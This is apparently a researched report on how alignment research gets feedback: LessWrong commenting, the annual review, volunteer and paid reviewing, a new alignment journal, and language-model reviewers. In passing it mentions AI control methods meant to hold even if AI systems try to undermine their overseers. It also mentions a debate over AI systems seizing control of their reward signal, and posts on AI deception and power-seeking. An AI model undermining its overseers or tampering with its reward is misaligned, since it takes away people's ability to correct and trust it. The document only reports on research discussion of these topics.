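LessWrong posts are still more likely to get comments than journal papers. The same analysis found that 18% of PLOS ONE papers had any comments, and the blog post gives a later figure of 10%. In the January sample, 78% of LessWrong posts had at least one. But a journal's referees have read a paper before anyone can comment on it, whereas an unaffiliated researcher's post may not have had any expert reader.

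Most people who read LessWrong don't comment. In late 2024, an answer to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters* put the weekly audience at about 40,000 logged-out users and 4,000 logged-in users, of whom about 400 commented. Few of those commenters could check a given proof.

### Why readers stay silent

In 2019 a LessWrong user reported after a research retreat that most of the alignment researchers there posted and commented little, if at all. The user hadn't had a chance to ask why, so opened a thread called *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* with some guesses and invited others to add their own reasons. Everyone who replied was willing to comment publicly at least once, so the thread may miss the reasons of people who never do.

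Several of them said that writing takes more effort than talking. In conversation, people can guess, speak loosely and work out an idea together, and they usually know what the other person already understands. A commenter has to write for strangers who may read the comment years later. One person felt that people on LessWrong expected comments to be very clear and easy to read, and judged posts against the work of the site's best essayists.

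One participant avoided writing short, quick comments because they would often reflect badly on their author. A mistake that people would excuse in conversation, where nobody has had time to think, looks careless in a written comment and remains visible. This is a particular problem for technical posts, because a reader who spends ten minutes on a proof is more likely to suspect an error than to find a counterexample. Gillen's first doubt about the natural latents proof was only a suspicion, and a more cautious reader might have kept it private.

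Finished results also give readers little to answer. One participant described the usual research post as a list of premises followed by conclusions, and thought that sounding so final discouraged comments. They noted that people who post their songs on music forums get fewer comments than people who ask for help. When a finished result drew few replies, they blamed their own writing and thought they lacked the skill to make questions interesting.

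A post may get no reply because its readers agree with it. *Writing That Provokes Comments* (2017) describes reading beautiful essays, having nothing to add, and upvoting them without commenting. It also observes that people comment on subjects they feel qualified to discuss, whether or not they are. Even a serious error in a post about machine learning will attract no comments if no reader knows enough to object. This is a worrying possibility for an unaffiliated researcher with an unusual agenda, because few people may understand the work well enough to notice a mistake.

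Some people stay away for reasons unrelated to a particular post. One person avoided commenting because they would check obsessively for replies afterwards. Another didn't want karma to pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average. Rohin Shah was discouraged by the dominance of what he called viewpoint X.

Some participants in the thread favored writing over conversation. One found that discussing a technical subject aloud took more time and energy than writing about it, and suspected that the forums had kept people like them and lost the rest. Another valued writing because it gave them time to check that an idea wasn't stupid. They said that people in conversation can easily convince others and themselves while still confused. So a researcher who moves a discussion to a private conversation may save time but miss an error that writing would have exposed.

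### Why researchers answer in private

Shah and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had been debating impact measures, which are ways of discouraging an AI system from causing large side effects. They switched from forum comments to private messages, and Shah estimated in the thread that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have in public.

Shah thought the immediate replies helped most and the absence of other participants made no difference. Privacy and the format helped somewhat, because a comment was expected to answer in some depth and justify its claims. In messages, he could state a claim without defending it, then explain only the points on which he and Turner disagreed.

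The saving came partly from leaving out what an outsider would need. Shah said the exchange was particularly bad for introducing new people to the subject, and that he might not understand it himself two months later. He posted a public summary afterwards. The user who started the thread pointed out that when researchers keep the full exchange private, nobody else can spot errors that both make.

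Shah later made a similar estimate for reviewing. The research he was most optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and he already gave their authors private feedback. He thought making this feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself, rightly in his view, to a higher standard.

Both figures are one person's impressions. The first compares two ways of holding a discussion, and the second compares a private note to an author with a public review. If the second is roughly right, a researcher could spend ten hours either writing one public review or helping ten authors privately. Shah guessed that his technical reviews on the forums had little value for anyone except the post's author. If so, the private notes are clearly the better use of his time. He may be underestimating what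 other readers learn from a review, but a reviewer who agrees with him has little reason to write in public.

### Authors outside the private conversations

Researchers who can get private feedback lose little when the forums are quiet. One participant in the 2019 thread, who said they were basically thinking alone, wanted more comments but wasn't surprised that people who could talk face to face at retreats seldom posted. Another preferred chatting with friends and high-status strangers to talking with "internet randos". The user who started the thread knew of a private mailing list run by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford. The list included some outsiders, but the discussions were mostly among the institute's own researchers.

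Even a public review is easier to write when the reviewer knows the author. Shah said that the technical reviews he had posted as comments were responses to specific people whose views he knew something about, and that he had written them with those people in mind. A reviewer who knows the author can tell which explanations to leave out, instead of having to guess or explain everything.

In a comment on Wentworth's guide, an independent researcher told newcomers that the forums could be seen either as a community that welcomes every new idea or as a place where alignment researchers discuss the problems and styles of work they already prefer. Good new ideas might therefore get little interest or feedback, the researcher warned, and newcomers shouldn't tie their self-worth too closely to the response. The researcher was speaking from experience and gave no count of neglected ideas, but the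 warning fits the reasons people gave for not commenting.

One organiser tried to interest the forums in an outside researcher's arguments. The organiser thought that readers tended to dismiss a post if an unfamiliar person used counterintuitive reasoning to reach an unwelcome conclusion. An author could overcome any two of these difficulties, but the organiser faced all three. Attempts to prepare readers failed, including warnings against hasty judgement and a series of posts on familiar concepts. The organiser then became more selective about what to post and held more one-to-one calls with established researchers, which left more room to clarify and paraphrase.

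That account concerns dismissive comments, and the organiser may have misjudged why people objected. But calls worked only because established researchers were willing to talk. An unaffiliated researcher in London, who had nearly been hired by local research organisations, described lacking that access. The researcher said that people working alone have to be very proactive to get any feedback, and that it is hard for them to know whether to persist with an idea. The researcher asked whether anyone nearby wanted to work together and exchange regular updates.

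### What silence says about a post

Authors who get no reply often try to interpret the silence. A commenter on *Writing That Provokes Comments* described this as Warnock's dilemma, after Bryan Warnock, an early user of the Usenet discussion network. He listed five explanations for why nobody answers a post:

- It is correct and complete, so there is nothing to add.
- It is nonsense, and nobody wants to spend time explaining why.
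- Nobody read it.
- Nobody understood it well enough to think a question worthwhile.
- Nobody cares about it.

An invented example shows how little these explanations let an author conclude. Suppose the researcher with the lemma about small training steps thinks it has a 50% chance of being sound. On this imaginary forum, 70% of sound posts and 60% of flawed ones get no comments. If nobody comments, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the lemma is sound as

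(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.35 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.54.

Flawed posts go unanswered almost as often as sound ones, so getting no reply raises the author's confidence that the post is sound only from 50% to about 54%.

Now suppose the author knows that an expert has worked through the proof. A sound post still gets no comment 70% of the time, because the expert often has nothing to add. But an expert who finds a flaw will usually mention it, so a flawed post now goes unanswered only 20% of the time. The calculation becomes

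(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.78.

The same silence now raises the author's belief to about 78%. Both calculations can describe the same forum if experts work through one post in five and flawed posts without an expert reader go unanswered 70% of the time. Overall, flawed posts would then go unanswered 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% of the time, as in the first calculation. Silence was weak evidence in that calculation mainly because experts had left four posts in five unchecked.

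Nobody has measured the real rates, so it is uncertain whether silence should raise or lower an author's confidence in a post. If readers tend to praise sound posts and ignore flawed ones, silence should make the author slightly less confident. Swapping the 70% and 60% in the first calculation would lower the author's confidence to about 46%.

An author also needs to know how carefully an expert read the post. The user who started the 2019 thread suggested showing authors how many times people had read their posts. That could show that someone had opened the page, but a page view doesn't justify the 20% figure. An expert who skimmed the natural latents proof could easily have missed the flaw that Gillen and Harwood found.

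### Ways of asking for a reply

A specific question gives readers something to answer. A commenter on *Writing That Provokes Comments* suggested asking readers for alternatives to the argument in the weakest section, two more examples of a new concept, or other ways to apply a model. The January sample barely tests this advice, because only two of its 50 posts had LessWrong's question label and most of the 50 got at least one comment anyway. The two question posts had 1 and 11 comments, despite karma scores of 2 and −7.

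Naming the claim most in doubt should be particularly useful for technical work, because it makes replying easier. A reader who wouldn't check an entire post about oversight might still answer the question "Does the Kullback–Leibler divergence obey the triangle inequality in step 3?" The answer fits on one line, and nobody will think it careless for ignoring the rest of the post. Asking also lets readers know they can voice a suspicion. But authors can only name doubts they have noticed. If Wentworth and Lorell had listed the odd cases they attributed to numerical error and asked readers to explain them, someone might have found the problem sooner.

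Authors can also tell readers what kind of comment they want. EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* provides a template with three options, from a request for comments that develop the ideas to an invitation to criticise freely. Authors who choose the gentlest option tell readers that criticism of the argument won't be as useful yet. Those who want errors found should choose another option and name the claim to check, because none of the three does.

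The best evidence supports writing to people directly. According to PLOS's blog, one researcher sent 166 emails to encourage comments on their PLOS ONE paper. The emails led to 22 email exchanges and eight public comments, two of them under pseudonyms. A professor the researcher had never met replied that most researchers let their published work speak for itself. The paper eventually received 14 comments, at a time when 90% of the journal's papers had none.

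About 13% of the emails started an exchange and 5% produced a public comment. If each recipient responded independently at those rates, an author who wrote to three people would have about a 35% chance of at least one exchange and a 14% chance of at least one public comment. Five emails would give an even chance of an exchange. An alignment researcher might do better by writing only to people whose results the post uses and asking each of them about one step. Adam Shimi did better when he shared drafts directly, but he was writing to people he could already ask for comments, and a newcomer's results may be closer to the journal author's.

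These methods can go wrong if an author starts counting comments instead of checking what they contain. For example, an unaffiliated researcher might get 40 comments on a post with a provocative title without anyone reading the proof. *Writing That Provokes Comments* warns that being wrong, stirring up controversy and writing about social norms all attract replies. Its author had seen people try to discuss important subjects, get no response and gradually become more provocative.

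A direct request can also make a lack of objections more informative. If a recipient replies that they worked through the disputed step and found nothing wrong, the second calculation roughly applies, and the author has a 78% chance of being right instead of 54%. The author should ask how far the person got, since "looks good to me" could mean that they read only the introduction. With the recipient's permission, the author can then post a summary of the exchange, as Shah did after his messages with Turner, so that other readers can check whether the author and recipient both missed something.

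## What the annual review adds a year later

Each winter, LessWrong users review posts from an earlier year, which gives authors whose posts drew no reply or only quick praise another chance to hear from readers. The LessWrong team compares the process to peer review. According to LessWrong's page on the review, the wait allows initial excitement to fade and flaws to surface.

RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, gave another reason for reviewing old posts in *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), which announced the review of 2024 posts. Mathematicians can verify proofs and many physicists can repeat experiments, but most questions discussed on LessWrong have no such test. People can rerun machine learning experiments fairly easily, but RobertM thought it unclear how much the results told anyone about the underlying question of whether and how AI will kill everyone. Reviewing a post a year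 later is a weaker check than verifying a proof, but it can be done for any subject.

### Nomination, reviews and the final vote

The process takes about two months. For the first two weeks, users cast preliminary votes for posts they consider important, and any post with at least two positive votes advances. Users then have a month to write reviews, which are special comments assessing a post. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote lasting another two weeks. Voters must at least skim a post's reviews before finalising their vote on it.

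Each user has 500 points to vote with. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. In general, a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, because each extra unit of strength takes one point more than the last. That is enough for eleven votes of strength 9 or fifty of strength 4, and anyone who uses more than 500 points has all their votes scaled down.

Users with less than 1,000 karma can vote, but their votes count for less. Established users' votes used to count three times as much as everyone else's. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) describes the current rule, which multiplies each vote by the value of the voter's strong vote. A vote of strength 9 counts as 81 from a user with 10,000 karma and as 9 from a newcomer. The organiser called karma a messy indicator of judgement and didn't want to give the users with the most of it too much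 power.

Voters can also see who wrote each post. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, Raemon (2024) says that the team hid authors' names and showed the results in random order in the first review, and asks whether to hide the names again. Hiding them would probably help unknown authors, although regular readers would recognise many of the posts anyway.

All seven reviews so far opened between 21 November and 5 December, so the review of 2025 posts should open in late 2026. As of early October, LessWrong did not appear to have announced that review or its rules. The last two reviews followed the same procedure, but the team says it may change the process dramatically.

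### How few posts get a review

Users nominated about 14% of the posts written in 2024. About 4% received at least one review and a positive vote total, and the site chose 1% for its permanent collection of the year's best.

| | 2023 posts | Share | 2024 posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 100% | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 662 | 11% | 671 | 14% |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 3% | 196 | 4% |
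| Chosen | 50 | 0.8% | 50 | 1% |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | | 94 | |
| Voters | 408 | | 363 | |

The first review, of posts from 2018, was much smaller. Only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and 39 people wrote 120 reviews. The voters had about 1,500 posts to consider and voted on 75. The number of posts has since more than tripled, while the number of reviewers has grown about two and a half times. The number of nominations has also grown since the review of 2022 posts, which had 339 according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, but the team still features only 50 posts.

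At the average rate for 2024, an author who published five posts would have had about a 19% chance of getting at least one into the reviewed group, if each post's chances were independent. A specialised post by an unknown author may well have a lower chance than average.

A review can also have little substance. One person who reviewed an influential post from 2022 called their review basically trivial and said they had written it so that people could vote on the post. The share of posts that anyone checked closely was therefore probably well below 4%.

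Most voters assessed only a few posts. Of the 363 people who voted on posts from 2024, 135 cast six or more votes. The other 228 cast five or fewer, so each could have spent at most 225 of their 500 points. A commenter on RobertM's announcement worried that only very active people could spend the whole budget, which would give them more influence on top of their extra voting weight.

Authors can use the annual review to draw attention to their own neglected posts, since a new review brings a post back to the front page. One author reviewed their own little-noticed post about worldviews, admitting that it was too hypothetical and could have been better written. The author also reported that they had sent it to two people who knew the subject, and that Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had said it looked totally correct. The author got this feedback by asking for it, then used the review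 to share it with other readers.

### Alignment posts among the winners

The review results for 2023 posts are a convenient way to check who does well. LessWrong sorts its winning posts into six categories, with AI strategy separate from technical AI safety (kave, 2024, *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*). A similar sorting done for this report, by title and subject, puts 27 of the top 50 posts under AI, not counting fiction.

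Eleven of those 27 count as technical if technical work includes experiments, mathematics, and proposals or assessments of technical research programmes. Seven of the eleven contain experiments or mathematics, including a method for steering the language model GPT-2-XL and a post on the mathematics of natural latents. A broader definition would add five posts that argue about how advanced AI systems would behave, such as *Deep Deceptiveness*. The remaining AI posts cover forecasts, policy and general arguments about risk.

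The authors are harder to classify, because *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives their names but not their employers. Based on public information, only one of the eleven technical posts clearly came from unaffiliated researchers, *Natural Latents: The Math* by John Wentworth and David Lorell, which placed 17th. A few others are borderline, including Vanessa Kosoy's account of her mathematical research programme. Most of the rest came from companies, universities, research organisations and a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers.

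We can't tell from these numbers whether voters were unfair to unaffiliated researchers, because nobody has counted how many eligible posts those researchers wrote. But the one clear success came from a well-known author who had been publishing on the site for years. Familiar names also ranked at the top of the review of 2024 posts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place and six of the 50 places.

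### Errors that reviewers found

One of the most laborious reviews concerned a paper on probing, in which researchers read information from a language model's internal activity. The paper's authors wanted to find out what a model treats as true without giving it labelled answers. Their method shows the model a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If those probabilities are *p* and *q*, training tries to minimise

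(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term penalises a probe for rating both answers true or both false, and the second penalises it for uncertain ratings. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

The reviewer spent about eight hours on the paper and its accompanying post, half of it rereading the paper and brushing up on earlier work. In their summary, they credited the paper with bringing the problem to a wider audience and showing that fairly simple techniques might make substantial progress on it. They also warned that probing was not their speciality and that they might have misunderstood something.

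Other researchers did much of the checking outside the review. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search (CCS)*, a 2023 post, showed that principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, could recover nearly all of the method's performance from the same pairs of answers. This technique doesn't use the formula above. A year later, a reviewer of that post said the formula had held some mystique for them because they had hoped to specify what they wanted from a probe in this way.

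Another weakness of the formula is that a probe tracking what a character in the text believed could also give 0.9 and 0.1, and would get the same excellent score as one tracking the truth. In later experiments, researchers put a character with an implicit opinion into the text, and the probes sometimes learned to predict that opinion instead of the truth.

Reviewers sometimes challenge a particular step in a post's argument. In a 2024 post, Alex Turner called a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI systems that seize control of their own reward signal nonsense, arguing that systems trained with rewards don't seek to maximise reward. A reviewer objected that Bostrom was describing a system that keeps learning while it operates and maximises long-term consequences, so Turner's point didn't apply. The objection was specific enough for Turner to check, but it came at least 11 months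 after he published the post.

Reviews can also correct other readers. One reviewer had considered giving a vote of strength 9 to a post attacking a common argument for AI risk, which says that many possible goals would make an AI system perform well in training, so it will probably acquire a wrong one. The reviewer thought the same reasoning would falsely imply that neural networks can't generalise, because many functions also fit their training data. They later cut the vote to 1, citing Steven Byrnes. This changed the post's ranking a little, but its author would have had to read Byrnes's reasoning to learn anything from the change.

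Kosoy wrote many of the more technical reviews of 2024 posts, and RobertM praised her for covering posts that other reviewers tended to overlook. In one, she reviewed her own proof of a bound on an algorithm's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best available strategy. She reported that a later paper had slightly improved the bound, and that nobody yet had an efficient algorithm for the harder version of the problem.

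In another review, Kosoy assessed a post on game theory and disclosed that its author had written it with her guidance, based on her work. She was an obvious person to judge it, but she could already have corrected it before publication. An unaffiliated researcher with an equally specialised subject may have no one like that to ask, before or after publication.

### Authors who revised their work

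The clearest changes came from authors rereading their own posts. One had argued that computer hardware was improving more slowly than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The author mostly withdrew the argument in a review of the post. It relied on measurements for one number format, and machine learning had moved to less precise formats and specialised circuits, for which hardware had improved faster. The author had already helped write an analysis of that faster trend.

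The annual review gave two authors a reason to return to old work, even when no reader had reported a fault. For the review of 2024 posts, Byrnes reread a series he had written and replaced the term "homunculus" with "Active Self" in six of its posts. The old term had bothered him since publication. He also added a figure to clarify how some preferences come to feel like one's own. For the review of 2019 posts, Turner published a rewritten version of his post on why AI systems might seek power.

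In January 2026 the organisers extended the review period and asked for deeper reviews, especially critical ones, of the leading posts. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* (2026) explains that these posts needed more thorough evaluation than they were getting. The organisers wanted authors to fix notable errors, but accepted that people disagree about what counts as one and that some errors take a lot of work to fix.

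Readers can see when authors and critics disagree, because a review with at least 10 karma can appear as a single line wherever the site features the post. The top-ranked post of 2023, which has one of these lines, describes AI control, a set of methods for using AI systems safely even if they are trying to undermine their overseers. A coauthor wrote in a review that other researchers and AI companies had built on the work. Wentworth argued in another review that the field was focusing on the wrong problem. He thought the main danger was relying on early systems to work out how to align much more capable ones, because people can't easily tell whether the answers are right.

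Raemon said Wentworth's review had changed his view more directly than any other, though he didn't fully agree with it. The post still won. Wentworth had made a judgement about importance, and future readers can learn from the one-line summary that someone competent rejects the premise, but not who is right.

Wentworth's own posts are reviewed too. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. One reviewer had paid the post little attention at first but found much of it insightful a year later. They gave it a vote of strength 4 instead of 9 because they thought Wentworth assumed too readily that researchers must work backwards from the hardest problem. Even an author who disagrees with the reviewer about how to do research can see from this which assumption to examine.

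### Reasons not to write a critical review

The review's rules discourage some critics. A post with no reviews can't reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first review makes the post eligible to win. One user pointed out that a critic would do better to "lie in ambush" until someone else had praised the post, and suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards eligibility. Someone replied that any review also returns a post to the front page, where people who like it may see it and vote for it.

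Another user proposed an "anti-review" to identify posts that had been widely loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. They argued that the existing process is meant to find good posts and includes no real attempt to prove popular ones wrong. Someone answered that anyone could compare the year's most upvoted posts with the review results. That comparison would find posts that had gone out of favour, but it would miss posts with errors nobody had noticed, because voters would still like them.

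Most people also have little reason to spend time writing reviews. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) lists 31 cash prizes for reviews, ranging from $50 to $200 and totaling $2,900. Someone who won the top prize for a review that took eight hours would earn $25 an hour. If RobertM is typical, few reviews change votes. He said that one review of a 2024 post had influenced his voting, but few others had.

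### What a year's delay costs

Posts from 2024 were between 11 and 23 months old when nominations opened, and reviewers started work about two weeks later. An unaffiliated researcher who posted a mistaken idea in January 2024 and kept working on it could have used up nearly two one-year grants before a reviewer pointed out the mistake.

Some corrections depend on evidence that doesn't exist when a post is published. Charbel-Raphaël, who wrote a widely read critique of research into how AI models work internally, reported a year later that some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic because of new results, mainly from sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. The strongest of those results came out after his post, so no commenter could have cited them in the first week.

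A year later, reviewers can also see whether anyone used an idea. One reviewer of a 2024 method for discovering unexpected behaviour in AI models thought the core idea was sound, but was sorry to have seen little use of it since. The organisers ask for this kind of evidence. Instead of hearing that a post was great, they would rather hear that a reviewer sent it to seven people and it helped them understand something specific. Such a report could support an unaffiliated researcher's next grant application.

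Other information loses most of its value with time. One researcher still stood by the claims of their 2024 project on how language models infer things about their users, but said the work turned out to be somewhat redundant with a paper they hadn't seen. A comment naming that paper would have been most useful before the project began.

The review would have been a slow way to catch the false theorem about natural latents. Users will be able to nominate the post in the review that should open in late 2026, so reviewers will reach it about 14 months after Jeremy Gillen explained the flaw.

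By then, reviewers will be better able to judge whether natural latents have helped anyone understand AI systems, which was hard to tell in 2025. This suggests checking details soon after publication and judging importance later, once people have tried to use the work.

The division can't be strict, though, because an unaffiliated researcher has to choose a direction long before the annual review. Two months into a project, they need an experienced person's provisional opinion on whether to continue, even though a reviewer may show a year later that it was wrong.

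## Reviews arranged on purpose

The annual review covers few posts and comes long after publication, so several people have tried to arrange careful reviews sooner, first with volunteers and later with paid reviewers and language models.

### Volunteer reviewers in 2021

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. According to *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, the series page, they wanted to find out what peer review for AI alignment would look like. They planned to write reviews, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually draft guidelines for an official review process on the forum. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project but didn't run it.

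Shimi admitted that he didn't know how to write a good review of a technical post. Like many people, he usually commented on posts close to his own research. The three already had some posts in mind, but only ones they felt comfortable with, so they asked the forum's readers for suggestions. They would consider almost any research, including forecasts and attempts to clarify a concept, but not podcast transcripts or pointers to surveys.

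At least five researchers suggested their own work for review, and two of them said it had attracted little or no feedback. One had received none on a speculative post about communication and human preferences. The other had summarised a published paper about choosing safety projects, and couldn't tell whether readers disagreed with the method or found it too obvious to discuss. A third researcher had cowritten a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, but people kept asking why they thought it was promising. This sample is tiny and includes only people who wanted reviews, so it doesn't show how common neglect was.

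Another respondent recommended starting with the highest-karma posts, because it was especially important to find flaws in work that people liked. That may be the best use of a reviewer's time for the field, but it would have ruled out the post nobody had commented on.

One researcher wanted authors who were confident in a post to be able to invite others to try to refute it. A post that survived this hostile review could earn more trust. The researcher argued that most forum posts explore unfinished ideas and that readers should keep tolerating gaps in them. An organiser had imagined a similar system, in which authors could request a review of polished work and receive a label showing that it had been reviewed.

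The organisers were less sure about reviewing research agendas, because they thought the part reviewers could assess was the research behind them. But an unaffiliated researcher may most want advice on an agenda before doing that research.

A reader objected to reviewing people in public without their permission. The reader said that fear of losing their reputation already discouraged many people from posting, and that an author's friends would read a review on the forum. An organiser replied that anyone publishing on an open research forum would value a thoughtful review, but agreed that reviewers should at least notify authors first. The organiser added that they had more or less done this for the first two reviews by asking people what they wanted reviewed.

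The forum still had no official review process in the winter of 2022–23, when a member of the LessWrong team wrote that many people wanted more review in the field. The team member hesitated to create a central process because they hadn't had time to commit to maintaining one and because alignment researchers had few shared standards of quality. They suggested using the annual review as a trial instead, and asked people to review some of the 88 alignment posts nominated from 2021.

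### The dispute over reviewers' competence

The team member had said that the subject had come up in conversations with people including Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shah replied that he wasn't optimistic. He had often complained that alignment work was confused or stated claims without arguing for them, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he didn't expect. Shlegeris said he felt the same way.

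The reply Shah received was that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the author. An invented example shows why this could be right. Suppose a draft starts with 100 errors and the author finds 80 before posting. A weaker reviewer would have found only 50 of the 100. If their blind spots are unrelated, the reviewer will find about 10 of the remaining 20 errors. But if the reviewer can find only errors that the author also finds, the review will catch nothing.

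The person who made this argument accepted that a reviewer could be too unreliable to help. If the weaker reviewer raised 40 mistaken objections along with 10 good ones, the author would have to work through all 50 to find the good ones.

One of the annual review's organisers noticed a tension in the sceptics' position. Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, at least on the points in question, so some competent reviewers must exist. The organiser guessed that both could write good reviews but were busy and didn't expect reviews to accomplish much. Shah said this was partly right.

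So the dispute was partly about whether reviewing is a good use of competent people's time, and the organiser was uncertain about that too.

The false theorem about natural latents gives each side some support. Most readers missed the flaw, as Shah would have predicted, but Gillen and Harwood didn't need to be better mathematicians than the authors to find it. Shah had said his enthusiasm for a review process would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what incentives they had, all of which anyone starting a journal has to decide.

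### A journal that pays reviewers

In the same discussion, another researcher described a possible journal for alignment. It would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return first reviews within about two weeks. The researcher said that existing academic venues considered four months fast and had few reviewers who understood alignment.

Some people had told this researcher that nothing needed fixing, because alignment researchers were already good at sending their work to peers. The researcher doubted this, because criticism from someone who thinks differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to write, so people probably ask for and offer too little of it. An independent researcher replied that they had often wished for someone to teach them how to publish in machine learning, because it was too hard to learn alone. Another participant preferred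 to pay for reviews on the existing forums, since a new journal would divide readers' attention.

Nearly four years later, on 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* that a journal of this kind was open for submissions. It has eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed many technical posts in the annual review. The senior editors usually recruit another researcher to manage each paper's review.

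The journal planned to accept authors with any affiliation or none and to charge them nothing. Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, set out a provisional pay scale:

pay = *q* × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + bonus.

Here *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and the nominal deadline is four weeks. The bonus is $300 and goes to the reviewer who writes a public summary of the review. A standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable to spend on reviewers.

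They had tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for the summary. With an average of 2.5 reviews, each paper cost about $850. The first reports arrived promptly, which the conference's deadlines may have helped, but reviewers were slower to answer follow-up questions. When the organisers described the trial, they hadn't yet paid anyone or surveyed the participants.

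Evidence from other fields suggests that paying reviewers mainly speeds up reviews. The website Mind Matters quotes a *Nature* report on two journals that tried paying reviewers about $250. Reviews came faster and were no worse, but both trials were small. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that pays $100 a review and charges authors £1,950 once it accepts a paper. Funders or institutions typically cover that fee, so an unaffiliated researcher could have trouble paying it. The Alignment Journal relies on philanthropic grants instead.

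Offering payment doesn't guarantee that reviewers will volunteer. In October 2026 the Alignment Journal's website listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. Two of the papers had none. The journal had only just opened, so it is too early to judge how long its reviews take. In *An Alignment Journal coming soon* (2026), the organisers hoped to get from submission to publication in about a month, but they called this ambitious and didn't expect to manage it at first.

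### Which papers the journal will review

The journal is open to every author, but *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026) explains that editors decline papers without review if they fail the journal's criteria. Editors look for claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark in the paper. They will usually turn away benchmark papers, reports of findings inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, and essays about research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Many unaffiliated researchers write posts of these kinds.

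A theorem like the one about natural latents, or a refutation of it, would fit much better. The journal invites counterexamples to claimed guarantees and accounts of failed formalisation attempts if the author can explain why they failed. A LessWrong post isn't enough by itself. Authors must normally post a version under their own names in one of five standard preprint repositories, such as arXiv or PhilPapers.

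To discourage careless submissions, one commenter on the first announcement proposed that authors put down a deposit, which would pay the reviewers if they rejected the paper as worthless. One of the journal's representatives worried that deposits would alarm universities and other institutions. The commenter then suggested asking for them only from authors who said they were independent researchers, but that would charge the people least able to get free feedback from colleagues. Someone else pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees and doesn't seem to have attracted too many bad papers. Its editors apparently manage by rejecting weak submissions before reviewers see them.

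A paper that gets past the editors should receive both kinds of feedback, because reviewers have to check that its proofs and arguments hold and judge whether it would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The discussion is confidential while it lasts. Under the April plan, a rejected author could ask for the discussion to be published, which gives reviewers some reason to be fair.

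If the journal accepts a paper, one reviewer writes the public summary for potential readers. ODYSSEY reviewers were instructed to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak. In one of the resulting summaries, the reviewer says that Aryeh Brill's paper on how general abilities appear in larger models doesn't explain why many general-purpose circuits emerge suddenly above a certain size. This criticism is specific enough to suggest what to work on next. Researchers whose papers are rejected don't get a summary.

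The price also limits how much work reviewers can cover. At $3,000 per review, covering all 4,826 LessWrong posts from 2024 would have cost about $14.5 million, and covering one in a hundred about $145,000.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review a paper for much less money. In one of the largest trials, the AI conference AAAI gave one model-written report to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. The conference clearly labelled the reports, which contained no score or recommendation. Each cost less than $1, and the whole set took under a day.

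AAAI then surveyed participants and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the model's reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality. The model did especially well at finding technical errors, raising points that people hadn't considered and suggesting improvements to presentation. About 47% of reviewers said it had caught problems that humans would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that humans would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of a paper.

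The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many of the alleged errors were real. A confident, detailed report can also impress someone who hasn't checked it. Still, respondents' complaints suggest that the model was better at details than at judging whether the work was worth doing. They said it was weak at judging novelty and significance, dwelt on trivial faults, wrote too much and sometimes misread the paper.

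Smaller trials had similar results. The medical journal *NEJM AI* used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers of clinical trials, and the models found statistical problems that some human reviewers had missed, such as implausible justifications for a sample size. The editors chose only manuscripts they already expected to accept, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the models review weak drafts. The Unjournal, which arranges evaluations of research in economics and policy, compared model and human ratings in about 33 to 45 pairs. The strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as closely as human ratings agreed with each other. These results are preliminary and have wide margins of error. Two reviewers can also give a paper the same rating without noticing the same mistake.

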